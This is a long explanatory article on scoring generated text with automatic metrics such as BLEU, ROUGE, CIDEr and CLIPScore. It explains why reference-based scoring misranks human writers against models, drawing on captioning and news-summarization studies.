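# Scoring Generated Text Against Human References, and Scoring It Without Them

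## How reference scoring works and why it cannot rank people against models

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses a program to score the quality of a translation, summary, image caption or other text. Human judges are trusted more, but they take much longer. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual check of the entries in one large summarization contest would take over 3,000 hours. For more than two decades, researchers have instead relied on having a person do the task once and scoring later attempts by how closely they resemble that person's work.

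This substitute can work for comparing one model with another. It fails, mostly because of how the scores are calculated, when someone wants to know whether a model writes better than people do or to compare other people's work with the model's.

### Terms and notation

The *input*, or source, is what the writer or model received, such as a sentence to translate, an article to summarize, or a picture to describe. The *output* is the text being evaluated, whether a model or a person wrote it. A *reference* is a text for the same input, usually written by a person, that the program compares with the output. Researchers call a reference a *gold standard* when they treat it as correct and as the best attainable answer. This is a strong assumption, because most references are one competent person's attempt.

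Write x for the input, y for the output and r for the reference. A *reference-based metric* is a function of the form

M(x, y, r)

and a *reference-free metric* is a function of the form

M(x, y).

Many reference-based metrics ignore x and compare only y with r. A metric that uses all three is a *hybrid*. In translation, reference-free scoring is also called *quality estimation* (QE).

Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, describe similarity to a reference as a proxy for quality, but it can be a poor one. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, call it a red herring, and cite a study in which a system's ability to produce human-like text could be unrelated to how well the text helped people do a task. Reference-free metrics need another proxy, such as a prediction of human ratings or, for the caption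 metric CLIPScore, the match between the caption and the image. Dropping the reference may not make scoring fair to people either. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that reference-free metrics favour models similar to the one inside the metric and disfavour human writing.

### How metrics measure similarity

**BLEU**, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It then combines the four shares, as *BLEUBERI* (2025) sets out, in the formula

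BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

where the wₙ are weights and BP is a brevity penalty. The penalty equals 1 for an output longer than the reference and falls as the output gets shorter, so that a handful of safe words cannot earn a high score. People report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

**ROUGE**, which Lin designed for summaries, measures the share of the *reference's* n-grams that the output contains. The ROUGE-L variant instead uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" both share only one two-word run with it, "the gunman". Counting two-word runs therefore scores them equally, while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. The caption metric CIDEr also compares n-grams but gives extra weight to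 rarer ones.

**BERTScore** replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) observed in *BERTScore* that, given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. It matches each output word to the most similar reference word and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches each reference word to the most similar output word and averages those similarities to get recall. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

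**COMET** (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) encodes the input, the output and the reference as embeddings, computes products and differences between them, and feeds the result to a small neural network trained to predict human raters' scores. This makes it a hybrid metric. Its developers get a reference-free version by leaving out the reference, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains.

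### One sentence, two translators

A small case shows what goes wrong with word overlap. The French sentence "Il pleut des cordes" means that it is raining very hard, though word for word it speaks of raining ropes. Let the reference be "It is pouring with rain". A simple overlap score is the F1 of single words:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in output + words in reference)

The literal and wrong output "It is raining with ropes" shares three words with the reference (*it*, *is*, *with*), and each text has five words, so it scores 6/10, or 0.60. A second translator writes "The rain is coming down in sheets", which is correct and idiomatic, but it has seven words and shares only two (*rain*, *is*), so it scores 4/12, or 0.33.

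The result depends on whose translation happened to become the reference. The table gives the scores both ways round.

| Text | Against "It is pouring with rain" | Against "The rain is coming down in sheets" |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining with ropes (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| It is pouring with rain | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The rain is coming down in sheets | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Each translator scores perfectly in one column and poorly in the other, although neither made a mistake. Embedding-based metrics could narrow the gap, since *pouring* and *coming down in sheets* are close in meaning, but they would still measure distance from one person's sentence.

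### Why the comparison is unfair

The unfairness builds up in three steps.

Compared with itself, a reference gets an F1, ROUGE and BERTScore of 1, the highest possible score. A model or another person can improve on the reference only by writing something different, which lowers the score. This kind of evaluation therefore can never show that a model is superhuman.

A metric trained on ratings does not necessarily give the reference the highest score. COMET's main version, for example, outputs whatever number its network predicts. The COMET paper also describes a version trained on rankings, which does give the reference the highest possible score. Its score is 1/(1 + f), where f is the harmonic mean of the output's distance to the input and its distance to the reference. When the output is identical to the reference, the distance to the reference is zero, so f is zero and the score is 1.

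**Reference scoring measures agreement with the person who wrote the reference.** That person defines the task, and a second person earns points only by writing what the first one wrote. For labelling tasks, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes the chance that a model's label matches the true answer from the chance that it matches the label people agreed on, and notes that many benchmarks have confused the two. Generated text adds a difficulty, because there is usually no single true answer to match. Conroy, Schlesinger and O'Leary (2006), in *Topic-Focused Multi-document Summarization Using an Approximate Oracle Score*, cite a finding that human summaries of the same documents have only about 40% of their words in common.

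A model trained on the work of many people picks up the phrasing they tend to share, while an individual's habits depart from it in one direction or another. Some metrics add to the advantage that shared phrasing has in scoring. Lin points out that ROUGE's formula gives more weight to words that appear in several references, and defends this by arguing that people normally prefer a summary close to the consensus.

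An idealized calculation shows how much this can matter. It is an illustration, not a model of any real metric. Suppose that every text is a point in space, and that human texts for a given input are independent draws h from a distribution with mean μ and total variance s², where s² is the average of |h − μ|². For two people's texts h₁ and h₂, the average squared distance is

E|h₁ − h₂|² = E|h₁ − μ|² + E|h₂ − μ|² − 2E[(h₁ − μ)·(h₂ − μ)] = s² + s² − 0 = 2s²

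The last term vanishes because the two people write independently. Now take a model that always outputs the mean μ. Its average squared distance from a person's text is

E|μ − h|² = s²

On this measure, the model is twice as close to a person as another person is. An evaluator who reads closeness as quality will call the model better than human, although the derivation doesn't involve quality. The model can score better than a person even if it is systematically off. If its output always lies at a distance d from the mean, its squared distance from a person averages s² + d². That is less than 2s², the average between two people, as long as d is smaller than s, the ordinary spread between people.

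The factor of two should not be taken literally, because real texts are not independent points and the average of two good sentences may not be a sentence. In some tasks, being near the average is a merit, because averaging cancels individual mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that a model can score closer to human references than other people do without writing better than they do.

Conroy and colleagues nearly built the model that outputs the mean. For each of 50 topics, they had summaries by four people and calculated what fraction of those people had used each content word. Their method, "Average Jo", then picked the sentences from the source documents that were richest in the widely used words. These extracts got higher average ROUGE-2 scores (overlap of two-word runs) than the human summaries. But unlike a real system, the method used the reference summaries to choose its sentences.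 Conroy and colleagues also had not asked anyone to judge whether the extracts were good, which they said would be necessary before treating the scores as a measure of quality.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulated labels to show how a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators assign one of two classes to each item at random, with probabilities that depend on the item. A simple model learns from 1,000 of their labels and then always outputs the likelier class. On new items, the annotators agree with each other at an F1 of 0.58, and the model agrees with them at 0.67. The model still scored higher when the annotators also differed in their thresholds, but a model that lacked enough of the information the annotators used could score lower than they did.

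The same pattern appears with current language models and real annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reran 14 published text-labelling studies. In the seven where people agreed least, agreement among people was 0.28, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between people and each model except the oldest was 0.29 to 0.44. In the other seven, the models' advantage mostly disappeared, with agreement of 0.61 among people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and the same models. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of items in an annotation task and with a language model on 95.7%. Neither result shows that the model's labels were more accurate than a person's.

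### Holding one human text out

There is a partial remedy, and it is old. If several people have written references for the same input, an evaluator can take one person's text out, score it against the others, and score the model against those same others. Repeating this for each person in turn and averaging gives a human score and a model score on equal terms. Lin built the procedure, known as jackknifing, into the ROUGE software for exactly this purpose. With C references R₁ to R_C, the average human score is

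L = (1/C) × Σᵢ M(Rᵢ, all references except Rᵢ)

Holding a text out of the references removes the ceiling, because no text is compared with itself, but it leaves the other two problems unsolved. In the rain example, each translator scores 0.33 against the other. The mistranslation scores 0.60 against one and 0.17 against the other, so its average of 0.38 is still higher than either translator's score. In the idealized calculation, too, holding a text out gives exactly the comparison of 2s² with s².

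More references do not necessarily help either. If the metric compares a text with the average of k references, the expected squared distance is s² + s²/k for a person and s²/k for the model that produces the mean. The person's expected squared distance is therefore twice the model's with one reference and ten times the model's with nine.

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, ran the held-out comparison on captions and translations, expecting the human texts to score higher. On COCO, a collection of images with five human captions each, people averaged a BLEU of 19.5 and a captioning model from 2018 got 30.3. On a Chinese–English news test with four human translations per sentence, people got 38.2 and Google Translate 41.8. The captioning model also scored higher than people on BERTScore, by 0.61 to 0.55. But people scored slightly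 higher on METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms, and on CIDEr for the translations and one set of video captions. Caglayan and colleagues concluded that researchers should not infer "human parity" from such scores, which some earlier work had done.

They also looked for the single sentence that would score best if it were used as the caption for every video in a test set. For one set of 670 videos, the best sentence was "A man is playing", with a BLEU score of 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a strong captioning system of the time. A caption that ignores the video can thus get well over half the score of a real system if it is close enough to what people usually write.

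Even when the answers are yes or no, held-out scoring can hide how much accuracy depends on agreement among the experts. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays and took the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer. Three other radiologists and several AI models then answered the same questions. The researchers reason that if a share p of experts supports the majority answer on an item, another expert will match it with probability p, so expected accuracy is p. Their results fit this prediction. The held-out radiologists had an accuracy of 0.95 where the five were nearly unanimous, but 0.63, not far above chance, where the five split three to two.

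How the radiologists compared with the models also depended on the level of agreement. For the label that marks medical devices visible in the image, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on the items with the most agreement, more than 22 points ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the most disputed items it was 0.72, below the models' score of around 0.76. Pooling the two kinds of item makes a weak model look as good as an expert, and Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. This is hard to do for translations or summaries, because two people seldom produce the same wording and almost every item would count as disputed.

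### Testing metrics against human judges

Researchers check whether a metric can be trusted through *meta-evaluation*, in which they collect human ratings of a set of outputs and measure how well the metric's scores agree with those ratings. In translation, most of the ratings come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation.

Many recent ratings use a protocol called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (*MQM*). A trained annotator reads the output beside the input, marks each error and records its severity. In the guidelines reproduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a minor error involves style, grammar or word choice, while a major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to use. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major one 5. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) adds two exceptions, 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage that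 is not a translation at all. Lower totals are better, and a translation with no marked errors scores zero.

MQM needs no reference, so it can be applied to a person's translation in the same way as to a model's. An annotator would presumably reverse the order that word overlap produced, giving "It is raining with ropes" a major error, worth 5 points, and "The rain is coming down in sheets" none.

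Agreement with ratings can be high at one level and low at another. At the *system level*, the question is whether the metric puts whole systems in the right order once it has averaged over many sentences. At the *segment level*, it is whether the metric can tell a better output from a worse one for a single input. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between BLEU and human scores across 16 English–German systems at WMT 2018. For individual English–German sentences from the following year, Rei and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Kendall's tau:

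τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (all pairs)

BLEU scored 0.248 and the best COMET version 0.427. This means BLEU picked the better of two translations about 62% of the time and COMET about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. These were also the easier pairs, because WMT leaves out pairs whose ratings differ by 25 points or less on a 100-point scale.

Results also vary with the task and the references. In tests of AI agents that answer questions about data with charts, *Lexara-RF* (2026) reports correlations with human judgment of 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore, against roughly 0.60 for metrics designed for the task. But *BLEUBERI* found that BLEU matched human preferences between chatbot answers about as well as leading reward models, which are trained to predict those preferences. Its references came from strong language models instead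 of people, and agreement rose with the number of references.

A good correlation with human ratings is not enough to validate a metric. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) proposes two further tests: the score should fall when someone removes or corrupts relevant information, and it should not rise when someone pads or rewords a text merely to raise the score. Meta-evaluations also often cover only model outputs, because the human texts serve as references, so they can miss a bias against human writing. A metric that ranked all models perfectly but took ten points off anything a person wrote would correlate perfectly with human ratings across those models, yet it could not show whether any of them had overtaken people. To detect this fault, an evaluator has to include human texts among the outputs and have judges rate them too.

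## Image captions: people ranked 250th

Captioning systems describe a picture in a sentence or, more recently, in a long paragraph. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues noted in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) that the main public ranking of these systems placed captions written by people around 250th. When they scored the captions by looking at the pictures, the human-written captions came first.

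### CIDEr and the COCO leaderboard

The ranking used CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches the way most people describe the same picture. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, observed that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like", and chose to measure human-likeness. To test the metric, they showed workers two candidate captions and a reference, without the picture, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference, not which was better. With 48 references per picture, the caption that scored higher on CIDEr was the one the workers chose 84% of the time.

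CIDEr reduces words to their stems and breaks each text into n-grams of one to four words. It then gives every n-gram k a weight:

weight of k = (k's share of the text's n-grams) × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose references contain k)

In a set of 5,000 images, a word that appears in the references for 2,500 of them has a logarithm of 0.69. For a word that appears in the references for only five, it is 6.9, ten times as much. For each length n, the weights form a vector g. CIDEr takes the cosine between the caption's vector and each reference's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if the texts share nothing, and averages over the m references:

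CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(g(caption), g(referenceⱼ))

The final score is the average for n = 1 to 4.

Giving rare words extra weight rewards a writer for noticing something unusual only if the references mention it too. If they don't, the unusual detail lowers the score far more than a bland one would. Suppose a caption and a reference consist of the same two words, each with weight 1, so that their cosine is 1. Adding a common word of weight 0.2 to the caption lowers the cosine to 0.99, while adding a rare word of weight 2 lowers it to 0.58.

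Vedantam and colleagues expected developers to tune their systems to the CIDEr score, so they gave the COCO evaluation server CIDEr-D, a version meant to be harder to game. It drops stemming, stops counting a repeated phrase once it has appeared as often as in the reference, and multiplies each match by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in word count between the caption and the reference. If the reference has ten words, a person who writes 14 loses a fifth of the match because of length alone.

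The organizers of the 2015 COCO captioning challenge chose CIDEr to rank the teams. *Show and Tell* (2016), an account by one of the teams, explains that the team therefore also used CIDEr to choose its model's settings. Other developers later trained models directly to maximize CIDEr scores. Human judges also evaluated the 2015 entries, and *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.44 between their judgments and CIDEr. With 12 teams, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

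Sharif, White and colleagues (2019) warned in *LCEval* that some metrics wrongly showed the best models outperforming people, making captioning look nearly solved. The leaderboard scored each entry against 40 references per image, but extra references don't help a writer who departs from the consensus, as in the variance illustration.

### Scoring captions against the picture

Kasai and colleagues built a scoring protocol called THumB and applied it to captions for 500 COCO images. Each image had five captions, one by a person and four by models that were strong at the time. Four of the researchers served as annotators and saw the captions in shuffled order without knowing their sources. One annotator scored all the captions for an image, and another checked the scores and changed them where necessary.

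Annotators gave each caption two main scores from 1 to 5. Precision measures how accurately the caption describes the picture, and recall measures how much of the important content it covers. The overall score is their average, minus small penalties for bad English, wordiness or offensive descriptions of people. Annotators mentally corrected errors before scoring recall, to avoid penalizing the same mistake twice. A caption with "dog" in place of "otter" therefore loses points for precision but can still get full marks for recall. The caption "there is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall.

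| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Overall | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

CIDEr ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators did, so a meta-evaluation limited to models would have found nothing wrong. Its ranking was wrong only for people, whose captions it scored about the same as the weakest model's. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore also ranked people below all four models. Differences in the references don't explain this, because every caption, human or machine, was scored against the same four held-out human captions.

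One picture shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray has made a rainbow. A model wrote "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street", which annotators gave 5 for precision and 3 for recall, and which had a CIDEr score of 139.2. Another model wrote the same sentence with "spraying" instead of "spewing". The annotators gave it identical marks, but its CIDEr score was 66 points higher, at 205.2. The human caption, "A busted red fire hydrant spewing water all over a street creating a rainbow", was the only one of the three to mention the rainbow. It got 5 for both precision and recall but had the lowest CIDEr score, 120.5.

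The models' captions also left out what was unusual in other pictures. For one, they described a man holding a racket on a tennis court, while the person's caption described a player's controlled excitement in front of a crowd. For another, which showed a man and a dummy, they described two men standing in a room.

The annotators were few and had designed the rubric themselves, so a different group might weigh precision and recall differently. But human-written captions scored higher than the models' on both, so changing the weights would not put a model ahead.

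### CLIPScore: comparing the caption with the image

CLIPScore does without references. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built it on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. The training pulled the embeddings of an image and its own caption together, and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. The metric works as follows:

1. CLIP's image network turns the picture into a vector v of 512 numbers.
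2. Its text network turns the caption, with the words "A photo depicts" in front, into a vector c of the same length.
3. The program takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and replaces any negative value with zero.
4. It multiplies the result by 2.5, because the cosines seldom exceed about 0.4 and the developers wanted scores that spread from 0 to 1.

In a formula,

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

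A hybrid version, RefCLIPScore, takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's cosine similarity to the closest reference. Against one set of expert ratings, Hessel and colleagues measured Kendall correlations of 0.512 for CLIPScore, 0.530 for RefCLIPScore and 0.439 for CIDEr.

In the THumB data, human captions had the highest average CLIPScore, at 0.791, just above VinVL-large at 0.784. In the annotators' scores, the human lead over the best model (0.31) was almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models (0.37). In CLIPScore, the human lead was less than a fifth of the gap between the best and worst models. Human captions and VinVL-large tied on RefCLIPScore, at 0.834.

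For individual machine captions, CIDEr and CLIPScore correlated about equally well with the annotators' judgments, at 0.33 and 0.32. When Kasai and colleagues added the human captions, CIDEr's correlation fell to 0.23 and CLIPScore's stayed at 0.32. RefCLIPScore still had the highest correlation, 0.41, even though its average scores did not separate the human captions from the best model's.

CLIPScore correlated better with recall (0.28) than with precision (0.17), while CIDEr correlated better with precision (0.21) than with recall (0.11). Kasai and colleagues suggest that image features help because reference writers sometimes left out important content. A text-only metric can't credit a caption for mentioning a rainbow if no reference does, but CLIP's embedding of the picture may capture it. CLIPScore is probably weaker on precision because CLIP learned to tell a picture's own caption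 from captions of other pictures. Recognizing the main objects is usually enough for that, and a wrong colour or number rarely matters.

### Small errors and the reader's purpose

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether metrics detect small errors. They took questions about images that a model had answered wrongly and turned each question into two nearly identical captions, one with the wrong answer and one with the right one. Over 38,383 pairs, CLIPScore failed to score the correct caption higher 46% of the time, hardly better than chance. Two other reference-free metrics did no better. People failed on 15% of a sample of 2,000 pairs, though some of those pairs may have been faulty because a language model had written the captions.

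Hessel and colleagues had reported a much better result, 87% accuracy, on captions in which someone had swapped one noun for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The difference may arise because a swapped noun often names something absent from the picture, whereas a model's wrong answer tends to fit something else in it. If a picture contains yellow trousers and a red car, a model may call the trousers red, and CLIP detects red in the picture. Ahmadi and Agrawal also found that CLIPScore rises with the number and size of the visible objects that a caption names, which is consistent with its stronger link with recall.

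An accurate description can still be useless to its reader. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A careful description of the gazebo helps a blind reader of an encyclopedia article on gazebos, but not a blind reader of the article on sculpture. CLIPScore receives only the picture and the description, so it gives the description the same score for both articles.

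To find out how much this matters, they asked 16 blind and low-vision people to rate 68 descriptions, each within a Wikipedia article. A description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as how well the reader could imagine the picture. CLIPScore's correlation with the overall ratings was 0.075, indistinguishable from zero. Its scores were still higher for descriptions paired with the right picture, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.43 when the researchers shuffled the pairs, but among true descriptions they did not track usefulness.

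They then tried adding the article's text to the calculation:

score = description · context + description · (image − context)

where each term is a CLIP embedding scaled to length 1. The first product rewards relevance to the article, and the second rewards what the picture adds to it. The correlation with blind readers' ratings rose to 0.20. With 68 descriptions that could still be chance, though the ratings of sighted people who saw the picture improved as well, from 0.14 to 0.33.

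In *ContextRef*, a larger and less encouraging test, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) took 204 descriptions from Wikipedia and damaged them or their surroundings in ten ways that should always lower the score. Most of the reference-free metrics they tried correlated with human ratings at around 0.4, but none passed all ten checks. Similarity-based metrics like CLIPScore scored a quarter of the descriptions higher after their words were scrambled. Metrics based on the text's probability under a language model always gave a description a higher score when it was repeated twice. Further training on the damaged examples fixed most of these faults in CLIP, but when the researchers swapped the articles around, the retrained metric's score fell in only 49% of cases.

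### Long captions and newer models

Current vision-language models write paragraph-long captions, while the models of 2021 wrote about ten words. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 current models with people. The human captions came from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long, carefully written descriptions. Between October 2024 and February 2025, annotators judged 6,522 pairs of anonymous captions, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The researchers had first tried scores from 1 to 5, but annotators could not apply them consistently to captions that all covered the main content.

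This time the best models caught up with people. OpenAI's GPT-4o finished at or above the human level, while most models with openly available weights stayed below it. GPT-4o sometimes included details the human writer left out, such as the house behind a puppy. In another pair the human caption won because it described a kitten leaping at a dog's face, while Qwen2-VL-72B described the kitten as standing on its hind legs. Even strong models struggled with unusual scenes, and one read a clock showing about 1:07 as 1:53.

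This result is better evidence of human-level captioning than the old leaderboard was, because the annotators looked at the pictures and judged the person's caption on its merits. But the photographs show everyday scenes, and the annotators were graduate students in language processing, including some of the researchers. The guidelines asked them to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person, but none of them was visually impaired, and the pictures had no surrounding article. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well be further ahead.

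Cheng and colleagues used the same votes to test the metrics. The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotators on a pair, with a tie as a possible verdict, and how well its ranking of the models correlated with the annotators' ranking.

| Method | Uses a reference | Same verdict on a pair | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | no | 0.683 | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | no | 0.628 | 0.930 |
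| GPT-4o as judge | yes | 0.627 | 0.943 |
| Choosing the longer caption | no | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| METEOR | yes | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| VDC-Score | yes | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| LongCLIPScore | no | 0.400 | −0.226 |
| CIDEr | yes | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | no | 0.325 | −0.574 |

CIDEr and CLIPScore tended to rank the models in reverse. CIDEr counts the phrases a caption shares with human references, but two people can describe a scene at length with few phrases in common. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so CLIPScore ignores the end of a long caption. LongCLIPScore accepts longer texts and still failed, which suggests that truncation is only part of the problem.

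METEOR agreed with the annotators on individual pairs nearly as often as choosing the longer caption did, but both methods systematically overrated some models and underrated others, so their errors did not cancel out over many pairs. On average, METEOR's estimate of a model's win rate was off by 8.2 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 4.4. VDC-Score, which turns the reference into questions and has a language model check the caption against the answers, ranked models well despite only modest agreement with the annotators on individual pairs.

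Giving GPT-4o a human reference made almost no difference to its judgments of pairs and slightly improved its ranking of models. A human reference would be a poor choice for comparing models with people, because the human entry is the same kind of text as the reference. GPT-4o was also one of the models being compared, so it could still favour its own captions despite its low average bias.

Later work partly disagrees about CLIP-family metrics. *MONET* (2026) compared human preferences with similarity scores from several image–text models and found that models accepting long texts, including LongCLIP, agreed with the human ranking. It recommends these models for long captions and calls the original CLIP unreliable. But it compared long captions from models such as Gemini with much weaker ones, including the images' original captions. Separating these is easier than ranking 14 capable models,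 so the result does not overturn the negative correlation in CapArena.

*VELA* (2025) presents a language-model-based metric for long captions and compares it with individual human evaluators. On two test sets, the metric agreed with the dataset's ratings more closely than the evaluators did on descriptiveness (by 0.3 and 5.1 points) and fluency (by 32.9 and 14.6), but less closely on relevance to the image (by 6.6 and 0.3). *VELA* suggests that the metric could replace people for judging fluency, but as with the labelling studies, closer agreement with the ratings does not show that it judges better.

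Telling good captions apart is still the hardest part. On CapArena's most closely matched pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 56% of the time, while another person agreed with them 62% of the time. *VCap* (2026) had people rank captions by five recent models on 500 images and compared their rankings with an automatic score used to train one of the models. The score and the people agreed on which of two captions was better 61.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study included no human-written captions, so it does not update the comparison between models and people. Tests of the metrics have not caught up with the longer captions either. *BEiTScore* (2026) notes that benchmarks built around small errors, such as a wrong count or a swapped subject and object, still focus on short captions.

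## News summaries: poor references and the dispute over human quality

The human captions in the COCO tests were good, but the metrics scored them too low. In news summarization, the references themselves were a problem. For years, researchers scored programs against texts that nobody had written for that purpose, and readers often preferred the programs' output. When language models also beat these texts, some researchers concluded that models had surpassed people. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, repeated the comparison with other human summaries and much newer models, and found that people did better.

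### Where the references came from

Most of the research used two collections. The older one, CNN/DailyMail, started as a reading-comprehension test. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) collected 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, along with the bullet points that both websites print beside their stories. A program had to read each article and fill in a name that had been blanked out of a bullet point. Summarization researchers later joined the bullet points and used them as references.

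Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built the other collection, XSum, in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They wanted one-sentence summaries that a program could not produce by copying. BBC articles often open with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author, and the web page labels it, so it is easy to extract. They took 226,711 articles, removed this sentence to use as the reference, and gave programs the rest as input. In XSum, 36% of the words in the references do not appear in the rest of the article, compared with 17% in CNN/DailyMail.

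The high figure partly reflects information missing from the article, though they took it as a sign that the summaries rephrase the article. Journalists write the body of an article for people who have just read the opening sentence, so they need not repeat a date or a full name. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example about the selection of a candidate for mayor of London. The reference gives the election year as 2016, but the rest of the article does not mention it.

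Maynez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unsupported statement. An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents something in the input, for example by calling a candidate a former mayor. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds something that the input neither contains nor implies, though it may still be true, like the year of the London election.

### Readers preferred summaries that scored lower

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI on people's preferences between summaries. They also hired labelers to rate CNN/DailyMail summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23, while the references averaged 5.54. The copied summaries were about 50% longer, which raised their score, but Stiennon and colleagues estimated that they would still have scored 5.68 at the references'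 length. A model that reproduced the references perfectly would therefore have done no better with these labelers than one that copied three sentences.

The researchers suspected a mistake and checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. The labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher in 20 of them, and had favored the references by a similar margin in only seven. Of the 20 references that lost badly, 13 left out a key point, often because the bullet points were written for readers who had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The labelers' instructions limited a summary's accuracy score to 5 out of 7 if it included even a small detail that the article did not mention.

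In the same study, ROUGE became less useful as the models improved. On summaries of Reddit posts, it agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a model trained to imitate references. When both came from a model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

Two years later, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that the system readers preferred was not the one metrics scored highest. They had three systems summarize 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. A version of GPT-3 received only a short instruction. BRIO, then among the best specialized systems, was trained on the CNN/DailyMail or XSum references. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization on both collections. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and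 the worst, using their own sense of what they would want while browsing the web. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. BRIO's was the best for 36% and 20%.

Goyal and colleagues then computed reference-based scores on older articles from the standard test sets. GPT-3 scored below BRIO on every metric for CNN, Daily Mail and XSum articles. On XSum, BRIO's ROUGE-L score was 41.0 and GPT-3's was 20.6. Researchers had generally treated a difference of five points as a reliable sign of higher quality. GPT-3 did slightly better against other systems, matching T0 on METEOR for the CNN articles, for example. The votes and the scores came from different articles, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

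T0 scored lower than GPT-3 only on the fourth collection, Newsroom, which was also the only one T0 had not trained on. The metrics therefore seem to have rewarded familiarity with the style of a particular collection.

Removing the references did not solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues tried seven reference-free metrics, some measuring overall quality and others factual consistency with the article. Most of them, though not QuestEval, ranked the three systems in the readers' order on XSum, but none did on CNN. The metrics tended to give lower scores to summaries that used fewer of the article's own phrases. GPT-3 copied more than its rivals on XSum's BBC articles and less than BRIO on CNN articles, so even the correct rankings on XSum may have resulted from GPT-3's copying. Two of the metrics, FactCC and DAE, had also learned what a good summary looks like from the reference summaries,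 so they were reference-free only when scoring.

### New references from freelance writers

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) measured how poor the references were and how ROUGE changed when better ones replaced them. Crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to its article, yes or no, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The XSum references averaged 0.37 for faithfulness, compared with 0.97 for the best model, a version of GPT-3 called Instruct Davinci. When the researchers showed that model five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness fell to 0.77, presumably because it had learned from them to add facts that weren't in the article.

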